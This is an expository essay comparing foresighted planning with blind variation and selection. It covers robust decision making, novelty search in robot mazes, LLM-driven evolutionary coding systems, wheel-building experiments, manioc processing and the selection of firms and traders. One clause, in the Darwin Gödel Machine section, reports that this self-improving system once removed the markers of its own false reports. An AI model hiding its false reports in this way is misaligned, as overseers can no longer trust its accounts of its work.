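Planners have developed methods for situations where they cannot reliably predict the future. RAND and the US military began this work in the late 1980s, and engineers and climate scientists later joined them. In *robust decision making*, analysts run each candidate plan through many simulated futures rather than trying to identify the most likely one. For each future, they record the plan's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best plan for that future. They then look for the futures in which a promising plan fails and try to improve the plan.

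Suppose the manager compares three plans in two futures, one in which the salt retreats and one in which it spreads. The first two columns of figures give harvests, and the third gives the larger of each plan's two regrets.

| Plan | Salt retreats | Salt spreads | Worst regret | Salt retreats, with an unlisted rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rice | 100 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| All barley | 60 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
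| Half of each | 80 | 45 | 25 | 5 |

Planting half of each crop is her robust choice. But suppose there is a rust, a fungal disease, that needs both crops to complete its life cycle. (Some real rusts need two hosts. Wheat stem rust, for example, also uses barberry bushes.) Planting both crops then produces almost nothing, and the plan that looked safest has a regret of 95. A plan is robust only relative to the futures included in the table. The method doesn't need probabilities, but it still requires a set of plans, a list of factors that might vary, a model that turns them into outcomes, and a measure of success. It handles Knightian uncertainty well but does little about unawareness.

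In *assumption-based planning*, another method associated with RAND, planners write down what their plan takes for granted, identify the assumptions it could not survive without, and ask how each might fail. This will uncover some hidden defaults, but only those that somebody can put into words. Loch and colleagues think that a team can often do a little better by breaking its problem into parts and asking where its knowledge is thin. In their case study of a startup, Escend Technologies, the managers correctly predicted which parts of the venture would bring unpleasant surprises without knowing what the surprises would be. One case proves little, but a catch-all is more useful when it is tied to a particular part of the problem, because the manager then knows where to experiment.

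*Adaptive plans* postpone part of the decision. The planner acts now, chooses signs to watch, and sets in advance the level at which she will change course. The manager might decide to switch from rice to barley when the water at her main sluice contains more than three grams of salt per litre. For this to work, she needs a measurable sign that changes early enough, a sensible threshold, and a response that will still be available when the threshold is reached. Pich and colleagues class such triggers as instructionism, because they work only for events that the planner has anticipated. Measuring salt would not alert the manager to a fungus, for example.

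De Meyer and colleagues describe a plant in which a thorough plan of this kind failed. The Circored project, a joint venture of an American and a German company, set out in 1997 to build the first facility for turning iron ore into briquettes with hot hydrogen. The team had listed the risks in detail, with preventive and contingent actions for each. The first phase of the start-up, in February 1999, went very well. Then one problem followed another, and hardly any of them were on the lists. Each repair required cooling the plant for days and removing explosive gas. The project manager kept telling the board that the latest surprise had been dealt with, and after more than a year the companies replaced the project's leaders. The plant was running successfully by March 2001.

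The engineers solved their unlisted problems one at a time, by learning. Because of the lists, everyone believed the risks were covered, so each surprise looked like incompetence. De Meyer and colleagues recommend judging such teams by what they have found out rather than by whether they hit the original targets.

The manager can build this into an adaptive plan by adding a trigger that names no cause. She could resolve to question her whole model whenever a harvest falls outside the range it predicted, much as Ortoleva's agent does after an unlikely observation. The trigger would cover salt, fungus or anything else that pushes the harvest outside that range, but it helps only if she still has time and seed to respond. The Circored plant could be cooled down and restarted, but if the fungus destroys every field in one season, the trigger will come after the last harvest. Recovery would then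 depend on whether somebody in the delta, for whatever reason, already had resistant seed.

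## When useful steps look like mistakes

Rice that resists the fungus is a poor crop until the fungus comes. Other practices are poor in every kind of year and are worth keeping only because they can lead to much better practices. Anyone who keeps such a practice appears to be making a mistake, and a process that keeps only what has already raised the harvest will eliminate it.

The American geneticist Sewall Wright illustrated this problem in 1932 with a *fitness landscape*. It resembles the rugged landscape of Sommer and Loch's simulated projects, with genes in place of choices and reproductive success in place of payoff. A *local peak* is a point from which every small step leads down, though there may be higher ground across a valley.

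In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary search that follows its measure of progress will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems the obvious way to free them, but it achieves nothing, and escaping begins with pushing them further in. The definition covers nearly any hard problem, but the cases that matter for comparing planners with populations are those in which measured progress leads away from the solution.

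### A farm with a valley in the middle

Suppose a family could raise fish in its rice field by digging a deep trench round the field, sowing a tall rice that stands in deep water, and stocking the field with young fish. The trench takes up land, and the tall rice yields less. The fish die unless they have both the trench and the deep water.

| Changes made | Designs of this kind | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
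| None | 1 | 100 |
| Any one | 3 | 90 |
| Any two | 3 | 80 |
| All three | 1 | 150 |

A farmer who makes one change at a time, and keeps it only if the next harvest is larger, will never leave the old design. Each of the three possible changes lowers the harvest by 10, so she reverses it. Better records would not help, because hers are already correct. If she inherited a field with a trench, she would fill it in, and her harvest would rise even though she had moved further from the best design.

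A manager with a correct map of all eight designs makes the three changes together and never has a bad harvest. If she could make only one change a year, she would accept losses of 10 units in the first year and 20 in the second, and recover both in the third. Foresight is most useful here because it lets her judge a step by where it leads.

But she needs a way to get the map. Thirty yes-or-no choices give more than a billion designs, so she cannot try them all and must understand how the changes affect one another. Even careful trials can mislead her. If she tests each change separately, finds that each lowers the harvest by 10, and assumes the effects add up, she will predict a harvest of 70 for the fish farm and never build it.

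### Crossing by chance

The households have no map, but luck affects which of them survive. Suppose that from time to time a household gives up farming and another takes over its land, bringing its own practices. The larger a household's harvest, the likelier it is to be the one that expands. Let r be the harvest from a new practice divided by the harvest from the old one. Whenever the number of households with the new practice changes, the odds that it rises rather than falls are r to 1. The chance that a practice found in one household eventually takes over all N of them is then

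(1/r − 1) ÷ ((1/r)ᴺ − 1),

or simply 1/N if the practice makes no difference to the harvest.

| Effect of the new practice on the harvest | Chance of taking over a hamlet of 10 households | Chance of taking over a delta of 400 households |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.25% |
| 1% lower | 9.6% | 0.018% |
| 10% lower | 5.9% | practically zero |

In a hamlet of ten households, a practice that lowers the harvest by a tenth is still more than half as likely to spread through the hamlet as a harmless one, because runs of luck are common among so few households. Among four hundred households, luck averages out and selection almost always removes the practice. Selection can therefore be weak either because the practice does little harm or because few households are competing.

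Wright argued that a species divided into small, partly separate groups could cross valleys in this way, though biologists dispute how often this has happened. The fish farm example shows how large the effect could be. If a household accidentally changes any given one of its three practices about once in a thousand generations, and the delta has forty separate hamlets, the first hamlet will typically reach the fish farm after roughly 300 generations. That hamlet can then expand into the others.

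If all four hundred households compete with one another, the poor designs never become common. It then typically takes about 17,000 generations for some household to make the third change during the short time that it happens to have the other two.

The hamlets' head start comes with losses. Many of them drift into trenches without fish or fish without trenches, and in the long run those that have not reached the best design harvest about 6 per cent less than they would with the old design. Strong selection would prevent these losses, but it would also remove the designs that lead to the fish farm, because useful and useless steps look the same in the current harvest.

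Lehman and Stanley cite Stephen Jay Gould, Michael Lynch and other biologists for the stronger view that complexity in nature arises mostly as a by-product of random change, and that selection often holds it back. They acknowledge that this view is controversial, and the fish farm example doesn't depend on it. Selection hinders the population in the valley, but once a household has all three changes, selection spreads them.

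### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley drew a more radical conclusion, which was to stop rewarding progress altogether. Their method, *novelty search*, rewards a variant for behaving differently from earlier ones. It begins with a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. The novelty of a new variant x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

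ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those behaviours, drawn from the current population and from a permanent archive. If the robot's three nearest predecessors stopped 5, 7 and 9 units away, its novelty is 7. Variants with high novelty reproduce with random changes, and those whose novelty exceeds a threshold enter the archive. The archive keeps the search from repeatedly returning to behaviours it has already tried, as a random walk might. The program checks whether each variant has reached the goal, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

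The experiments tested the method on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends near the goal. A small neural network controlled each robot by turning its sensor readings into movements, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks and added to them over time. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, another for finishing somewhere new, and a third at random. In the harder maze, the robots had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it.

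In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) later built harder mazes and added another method, called surprise search. It groups the finishing points of the last two generations into clusters, extends each cluster's movement in a straight line to predict where the next generation will finish, and rewards robots that finish far from those predictions.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Random rewards | Novelty | Surprise |
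|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley, medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 | – |
| Lehman and Stanley, hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 | – |
| Lehman and Stanley, hard with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | – | 5 of 100 | – |
| Gravina and colleagues, very hard | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Gravina and colleagues, extremely hard | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

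In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than rewarding robots at random. Even in the medium maze, where it always succeeded, rewarding progress took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for rewarding novelty. Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage for novelty in a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. The robot averaged 4.0 metres when they rewarded novelty and 2.9 metres when they rewarded distance, and more than 40 per cent of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling over, and once it has tried the easy ones, the remaining new behaviours include staying upright.

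Gravina and colleagues tuned surprise search and novelty search separately for each of these mazes. They then kept the settings fixed across 60 randomly generated mazes. Surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search in 40 per cent of them and less often in 8 per cent. Rewarding closeness to the goal did better than novelty search in 15 per cent, so progress is not always a bad guide. When they replaced surprise search's predictions with random points, it failed in the hardest mazes, which suggests that the predictions were useful. The predictions concern where the search is heading and contain no information about which robots will succeed, so the variation remains blind.

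The evaluator explains the failures more accurately than the pursuit of the objective, which Lehman and Stanley blame. The goal was to reach a particular place, but the evaluator scored robots by their straight-line distance from it, ignoring the walls. A planner with a map could have scored them by the distance left to travel along the corridors, which would have removed much of the deception without changing the goal. Novelty search is valuable when nobody has such a map, which may be the usual situation in ambitious projects.

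The maze with missing walls shows a limit of novelty search. A robot that leaves the maze can always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, so it can earn rewards indefinitely without learning anything about mazes. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, there were vastly more behaviours to tell apart, but novelty search still solved the closed maze about as quickly, so the size of the space can't be the whole explanation. Novelty search works well where physical constraints make most new behaviour depend on a useful skill. A family farming in a delta could keep trying new methods and still starve, because there are endless ways to farm badly.

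The other objection is that people with a goal were in charge throughout. Lehman and Stanley described robots by their finishing positions because the task was to reach a position, and they counted a run as a success only if a robot reached the one they had chosen. They concede that the search would otherwise go on producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which would interest nobody. They also advise against reading their results as proof that novelty is better, and suggest using it to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it. Novelty search is therefore evidence against rewarding every step by its measured progress. It is not evidence against having a fixed final goal, since the experimenters had one all along. (Whether a single agent can pay for this much exploration is a separate matter, taken up later.)

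### Language models that propose the changes

Recent systems combine evolutionary search with language models. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person gives it a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores code. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones to produce new candidates (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses ranging from physics to electricity grids.

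AlphaEvolve keeps some lower-scoring programs to preserve variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two techniques it uses to do this. *Islands* are separate populations of programs. *MAP-Elites* sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and complexity, and programs compete only within their own cell. A long program with a mediocre score can survive because it is the best of the long ones, and it may later become the parent of a better program. Broken programs can't survive this way because only correct programs enter the database.

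The language model's training and the feedback it receives steer the changes, so they are not blind, and this affects how a search crosses valleys. A single rewrite can change many lines together, just as the manager dug the trench, changed the rice and bought the fish in one season, so the search never has to keep the poor designs in between. When such a system succeeds on a deceptive problem, the archive may have preserved a useful failure, or the model may have jumped over the valley.

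*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how much luck these rewrites involve. The researchers took 36 cases where a search had found a new best program and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically earned 76 per cent of the original score. A blind mutation repeated ten times would rarely do so well. The information in the prompt and the model's training evidently accounted for much of each breakthrough.

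### What the weaker variants contribute

The clearest comparison comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the system that once removed the markers of its own false reports. It started with one coding agent, built on a 2024 language model whose weights never changed. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive. That agent studied logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement, and rewrote its own code to include it. Every new agent that could still edit code entered the archive, whatever its score. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring were more likely to become parents, but every agent had some chance.

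| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Can modify any agent in the archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

SWE-bench and Polyglot are collections of programming tasks, and the figures are the shares of tasks solved. On SWE-bench, the full system scores 27 points higher than the version that always builds on its latest agent, but only part of that gap comes from keeping an archive of weaker variants. The rest arises because that version cannot return to an earlier, better agent after a bad change. The version that always builds on the best agent so far can do this, and it reaches 39.7 per cent. The full system scores about 10 points more, which is the gain from sometimes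 building on agents other than the best. That gain is a third of the full system's total improvement on SWE-bench, and the proportion on Polyglot is also a third.

Improving the agent that writes the changes contributed about as much as keeping a broad archive. When the starting agent wrote all the changes, performance stopped at 39 per cent, even with the full archive available. Informed proposals and a broad archive each appear to add roughly 10 points once the other is in place.

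Crossing valleys may account for even less than a third. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their own parents, and Zhang and colleagues present these dips as steps that a greedier search would have missed. However, the system tested most agents on 60 tasks at most, and a score from 60 tasks is uncertain by about six percentage points, so some of the dips may have been bad luck. A search that always builds on the highest-scoring agent is also likely to build on one that got lucky, so choosing among more agents would help even on a landscape without valleys. The eight-point gap on Polyglot amounts to four tasks out of fifty. Three repeats of the full system there averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the full system's result seems stable.

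*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring a whole *clade*, meaning an agent and its descendants. A weak agent with excellent offspring can therefore count as a success. Scoring a clade still requires waiting for some of the offspring or guessing what they will be like.

Starting from something weak may help too. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, evolved *heuristics*, the rules that planning programs use to estimate how far they are from a goal. Nine of their eighteen runs began with FF, a strong hand-designed rule, and the other nine began with a rule that gives no guidance. Runs from the uninformed rule ended with training scores between 0.528 and 0.606, and runs from FF between 0.543 and 0.586. The weak start gave more variable results,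 but three of its nine runs beat every run from FF. On new problems, the best heuristic evolved from the uninformed rule solved 368 of 720 tasks, while the best one evolved from FF and the best hand-made one each solved 352.

This is what one would expect if FF sits on a local peak, where small improvements to it don't lead to a much better heuristic, but the evidence is thin. If the starting point made no difference, the three best runs of the eighteen would still all come from the uninformed half about one time in ten. The best heuristic from the uninformed start was also a version of FF, which the language models had memorised, so they did not reach it by exploring unfamiliar heuristics. Gestrin and Seipp used a MAP-Elites grid and three islands in every run, so their comparison tests the effect of the starting point, not the effect of keeping weaker variants.

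In many runs of such systems, there may be little deception to overcome. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, with 100 rounds per run. The typical line of descent from the starting program to the best one had only four steps on competitive programming problems and six on mathematical ones, so most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. On the mathematical problems, they also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 further tests. This is ordinary hill-climbing, which a step-by-step improver does well. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

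The systems also didn't make very good use of their failures. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted. Some of this may be useful backtracking, since a line that failed in one program might work in another, but the share grew steadily during nearly every run, which looks more like unproductive repetition. Novelty search keeps an archive to prevent this.

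Weaker variants can also become useful when the landscape changes. In *Preparing for the Unexpected*, Gabor, Belzner and colleagues (2018) simulated planners that route work through a factory with 25 machines, five for each of five tasks. Halfway through, a different set of machines broke down without warning. A planner that had rewarded variety among its candidate routes, as well as short distances, lost much less on average than one that had pursued only the shortest route. Some of its alternative routes, which had been inferior while the machines they avoided were working, became the best available when those machines failed.

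## How much human cultures and firms have adapted without foresight

In the mazes, programs and simulated factories, experimenters chose the goal and wrote the scoring rule. Nobody did this for most of the things people rely on, such as bows, bread and banks. Their history is evidence for blind variation, as among the delta's households, if they improved mainly because lucky variants spread, and for planning like the manager's if people mostly foresaw the improvements.

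Mesoudi (2007) argues in *Foresight in cultural evolution* that culture can evolve in the way species do, even though people aim their inventions at known problems. Many social scientists think this foresight rules out such evolution, but Mesoudi says they confuse foresight with clairvoyance. If inventors were clairvoyant, every new idea would work and selection would have no effect. Real inventors extrapolate from experience and are often wrong, so their ideas differ in quality, and some spread while others disappear.

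He adds that evolution itself has produced a kind of foresight. Rats readily learn to connect nausea with a taste but not with a sight or sound. Honey bees learn a flower's smell first, then its colour, then its shape, which is the order of how reliable these cues are. Starving *E. coli* mutate faster, though this is still blind variation as defined at the start, because harmful mutations become more common too. His argument that foresight and Darwinian evolution are compatible is convincing, but it does little to show how many human improvements came from foresight, because the two would be compatible whatever the share.

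Mesoudi also argues that people foresee less than they think. He draws on Simonton to list discoveries that began with accidents, including X-rays, penicillin, Teflon and Velcro. Thomas Edison thought offices would use his 1877 phonograph to record dictation, and he opposed using it to play music. In experiments, people underestimate how long their own tasks will take and often copy others instead of working things out.

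A list of lucky accidents cannot show how often planned inventions succeed, and Mesoudi concedes that researchers may have picked cases that support their view. He proposes a systematic database of inventions instead. Someone also had to recognise that the accidents were useful. Edison correctly foresaw that a machine could record sound and play it back, but he was badly wrong about who would buy a phonograph. Mesoudi reports that Edison's notebooks show he habitually pursued several lines of work at once, which is sensible for someone who knows he cannot tell which will succeed.

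### Faster wheels, with or without better theories

In 2019, Mesoudi, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and Robert Boyd ran a more controlled test, asking 140 students in France to speed up a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, while weights further out on the top and right-hand spokes give it a better start.

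The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students' pay depended partly on how well the next person did. After the tries, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. In half of the 28 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked.

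In the chains without theories, the average speed on the last try rose from 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel did about 154. The students' understanding of the wheel, as measured by the prediction test, barely changed, with scores of 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

The written theories made little difference to speed. Only six of the 56 theories that students inherited covered both factors that matter. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and came to understand that factor better and the other worse. A manager who inherits her predecessor's model of the delta may run the same risk.

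A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak objected to the test, as its members describe in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Students could answer "no difference", which was never correct, so anyone guessing evenly would choose it on a third of the questions. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed. The objection explains why scores were low better than why they didn't rise, since students who had learned something should have chosen "no difference" less often. But ten questions are a crude measure, and a longer test is more likely to detect a small improvement.

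Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. They graded the written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were related to neither theory grades nor wheel speed. They conclude that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but the test asked them to compare wheels. However, everyone after the first generation had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement in grades may come from the text they were given rather than from what they worked out themselves.

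These tests measure understanding after the event, so they don't show how much it contributed. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied whether there was anything to understand. They put 900 people into chains of five and paid them up to 40 pence a try. Some saw a simulated wheel. Others set four unlabelled sliders and weren't told that these followed the same physics. A third group set sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, so a good arrangement gave no clue to where a better one might be. In the second experiment, they changed the wheel and rewarded slow ones.

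| What participants worked with | Average gain per generation, experiment 1 | Average gain per generation, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A visible wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's physics | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

Chains improved even when understanding was impossible, simply because people tried things and passed on what had paid well. The differences between the gains in each column are too small to be reliable. The groups with something to understand were still well ahead in payoff, by about 11 pence in the first experiment. Much of that lead was luck, because people like symmetrical arrangements and a symmetrical wheel always rolled in that experiment. The second experiment removed this advantage, and the lead shrank to about 4 pence, most of it gained in the first three generations. After that, a rough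 idea of the physics was not enough to distinguish the best arrangements from similar ones that did not roll at all.

Foresight therefore helped most at the beginning, when almost any sensible idea was an improvement. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who studies how traditions spread, said that students in the original experiment avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel, so they partly understood how it worked.

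These experiments don't test a population whose goals drift. Every participant wanted a higher score and received an exact score within moments. Even the chains with shuffled payoffs are closest to the manager who sows 400 plots by lot, because people with a fixed aim did the selecting. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that moving sliders on a screen much resembles a lifetime of making bows. But Saral and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that bow makers among the Hadza, a people of Tanzania, have a limited grasp of what makes a bow efficient, so the laboratory result is not wholly artificial.

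### Why manioc bread has to wait

People get slower and less reliable feedback from their food. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that contains cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made its preparation the standard example of a practice that works for reasons its users do not know, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes his account at length. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid for a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

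Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but in the most toxic varieties it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre and nerve damage years later. A woman who dropped the remaining steps would save hours every day and notice nothing wrong, and when her family fell ill she would have no reason to blame the bread. Taste is therefore a misleading evaluator, and the illness appears too late for anyone to learn from it. Henrich concludes that people do better here by trusting tradition than by reasoning about it.

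He supports this with a natural experiment. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of processing it. It became a staple, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa hundreds of years later. Some groups have developed good methods, but these are spreading slowly.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin wondered whether people leave the mixture to stand because it tastes better. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich used, told them that the delay gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and that it is "costly in time, but not effort". The hard work is in the early steps, whose benefits anybody can notice. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may like sour bread only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by giving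 both kinds to people from other cultures.

If they are right, the tradition can continue without blind faith. But the Tukanoans' protection would be no more planned, because they would be waiting to get better-tasting bread and avoiding poison by accident. The households in the delta could acquire resistant rice in the same way, by preferring grain with a thick husk because it is pleasant to chew.

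The African comparison is also weaker than it looks. In a comment on Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019), one reader conjectures that Amazonians may have evolved a better tolerance for cyanide over thousands of years. The same reader thinks deliberate tinkering explains the whole method, and cites outbreaks in which people fell ill within hours. Those outbreaks show that people can discover acute poisoning, which Henrich does not deny, but not that anyone could trace a goitre to bread eaten years before.

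Hunger can also lead people to skip steps they know are necessary. A comment on Mercier and Morin's post quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed roots, so poor farmers sold all they had and came home so hungry that they ate unprocessed ones. Part of Africa's difficulty with cassava may therefore be poverty rather than missing knowledge.

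Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, note that the Tukanoans mainly grow high-cyanide manioc although safer varieties are available, and set out to test whether the toxic varieties yield more. Manioc is fair evidence that people can keep a useful practice without knowing its full use, but poor evidence that they found the practice blindly, because nobody recorded how they found it.

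### Firms that succeed without meaning to

Firms leave better records, and economists have long argued about how much their managers foresee. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that under uncertainty a manager cannot simply choose the most profitable action, because each action could lead to many possible profits. Firms survive on the profits they actually make, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

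Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might praise them for their wisdom. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will appear to have adapted, though no traveller has changed course. In the same way, an economist can predict that higher wages will favour firms with more machines, even if no owner responds to wages.

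Alchian's account leaves room for managers to think. He expected them to copy successful rivals, and noted that they sometimes innovate by copying badly. He also recognized the problem of local peaks, illustrating it with a short-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of its own stone but may never reach the top of the heap.

Edith Penrose replied in 1952 that Alchian's analogy between firms and organisms leaves out the source of competition. Organisms compete because they have more offspring than the land can feed, whereas firms compete because people set up businesses to make a profit. If nobody sought profit, there would be little pressure to eliminate unprofitable firms. Her reply is a good objection to a theory in which nobody has purposes, but a milder form of Alchian's argument survives, in which everyone may be trying to make money with no idea who will succeed.

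Selection can also be too weak to do what Alchian describes. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen large Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, mainly through routine measures such as tracking defects and keeping stock in order. Competition had not forced the owners to adopt these practices or driven them out of business. Many owners had not known about them or had not believed they would help.

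In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that firms find it hard to change because they have invested in particular equipment and skills, their managers have incomplete information, and any reorganisation threatens somebody's position. An industry therefore changes mostly when new firms replace old ones. In 1984 they added that selection partly produces this rigidity, because customers and investors favour reliable organisations, and the routines that make a firm reliable also make it rigid. They counted an organisation's stated goals among the features most dangerous to change.

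If they are right, an industry can drift even though the individual firms in it hardly do. How right they are depends on the industry. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops displacing less productive ones that closed. They had earlier found that about half of the growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 came from plants that improved while staying open.

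The retail result does not show that selection worked without foresight, because branches of large national chains played a disproportionate part among the new shops. Each chain's headquarters had chosen the sites and copied a format that it already knew to work. It planned the replacement of old shops by new ones, even though the shops themselves did not adapt. Counting how many shops open and close therefore cannot show how much foresight an industry uses.

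### What strategic foresight consists of

In *Evolution Cum Agency* (2016), Giovanni Gavetti and Anoop Menon try to describe the foresight that evolutionary accounts leave out. They build their model around Charles Merrill, who turned Merrill Lynch into a stockbroker for the middle class. Merrill had spent much of the 1930s on the Safeway grocery chain. When he returned to brokerage in 1940, he treated it as another kind of chain store, with many small customers, plain information, and brokers paid salaries instead of commissions. Gavetti and Menon argue that a strategist like Merrill can use a mental picture of the business to see an opportunity far from current practice, where rivals who improve step by step would not look.

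In an earlier model by Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal (2000), the planner has only a rough picture of her options. She sees some of the choices that matter, and knows the average payoff of each option over everything she cannot see. Suppose the manager of the fish farm described earlier can compare only "trench" and "no trench". The four designs without a trench yield 90 on average and the four with one yield 100, so she digs the trench, although a trench on its own lowers the harvest.

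Suppose she then settles the other two practices at random and afterwards makes whichever single change helps most. She reaches the fish farm in three cases out of four. Without even this crude map, starting from a random one of the eight designs, she would reach it only half the time. A little foresight about where to begin can be worth more than a lot of careful improvement afterwards. (She would, of course, need to have got the averages from somewhere.)

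Merrill is a single case, and Gavetti and Menon chose him because he succeeded, so he might resemble the café owner who was right by luck. He had more to go on than she did, since grocery chains had already shown that low margins and many customers could be profitable. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence from a randomised trial. They gave 116 Italian start-ups the same general training but taught half of them to state a theory of their business, derive predictions and test them. That half earned more revenue and was more likely to switch to a different idea. Apparently these founders benefited more from finding out sooner that they were wrong than from being right at the start.

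### When markets favour accurate forecasters

Even if most people forecast badly, they might lose their money in markets to those who forecast well. Selection would then produce foresight. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, and separately Alvaro Sandroni, worked out when this happens.

In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who all save the same share of their wealth. Those who bet in proportion to the true probabilities, as Kelly's gambler does, end up with all the wealth. But if nobody bets this way, the most accurate trader may not win. A trader who knows the true odds can lose everything by betting it all on the more likely outcome, as the all-barley family did, while one who wrongly thinks the odds are even will survive if she divides her bets. In 2000 Sandroni showed that the most accurate traders do win if all traders choose how much to save and are equally patient. This holds in a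 *complete market*, where people can trade claims on every possible event.

Blume and Easley's general result, published in 2006, follows from how such traders divide up consumption. Let δ be the weight a trader puts on next year's consumption relative to this year's, P the probability she gave in advance to everything that has happened so far, and u′(c) the value to her of a little more consumption when she already has c. In a complete market, two traders i and j trade until

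u′(cᵢ) ÷ u′(cⱼ) = K × (δⱼ/δᵢ)ᵗ × (Pⱼ/Pᵢ),

where t is the number of years and K depends on their starting wealth. If they are equally patient and i forecasts worse, Pⱼ/Pᵢ grows without limit. The total supply of goods is limited, so this can happen only if i's consumption falls towards nothing. In the long run, the traders who survive are those with the highest value of

log δ − R,

where R is the same measure of loss as before, with a trader's beliefs in place of a family's mixture of seed.

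A trader who puts the chance of a dry year at 50 per cent when it is 60 per cent has an R of 0.020. If her rival is equally patient and knows the true chance, and both have preferences that make consumption proportional to wealth, her wealth relative to the rival's halves about every 34 years, which is most of a career.

The market may not correct her at all if she is more patient. Suppose her δ is 0.98 and her accurate rival's is 0.95. Her score is then −0.040 and the rival's is −0.051, so the trader with the wrong beliefs ends up with all the wealth. Patience is part of what people want, so markets select goals as well as forecasts. The herders have the same advantage over the manager, as long as she gives away her surplus.

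Blume and Easley also compare traders who learn by Bayes's rule. Wealth shifts towards traders whose beliefs allow for the truth and, among these, towards those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. A forecaster who considers many possibilities therefore loses wealth to one who considers fewer, as long as the truth is among those fewer. After the fungus arrives, the narrower forecaster loses everything, but by then the other may have little left to bet with.

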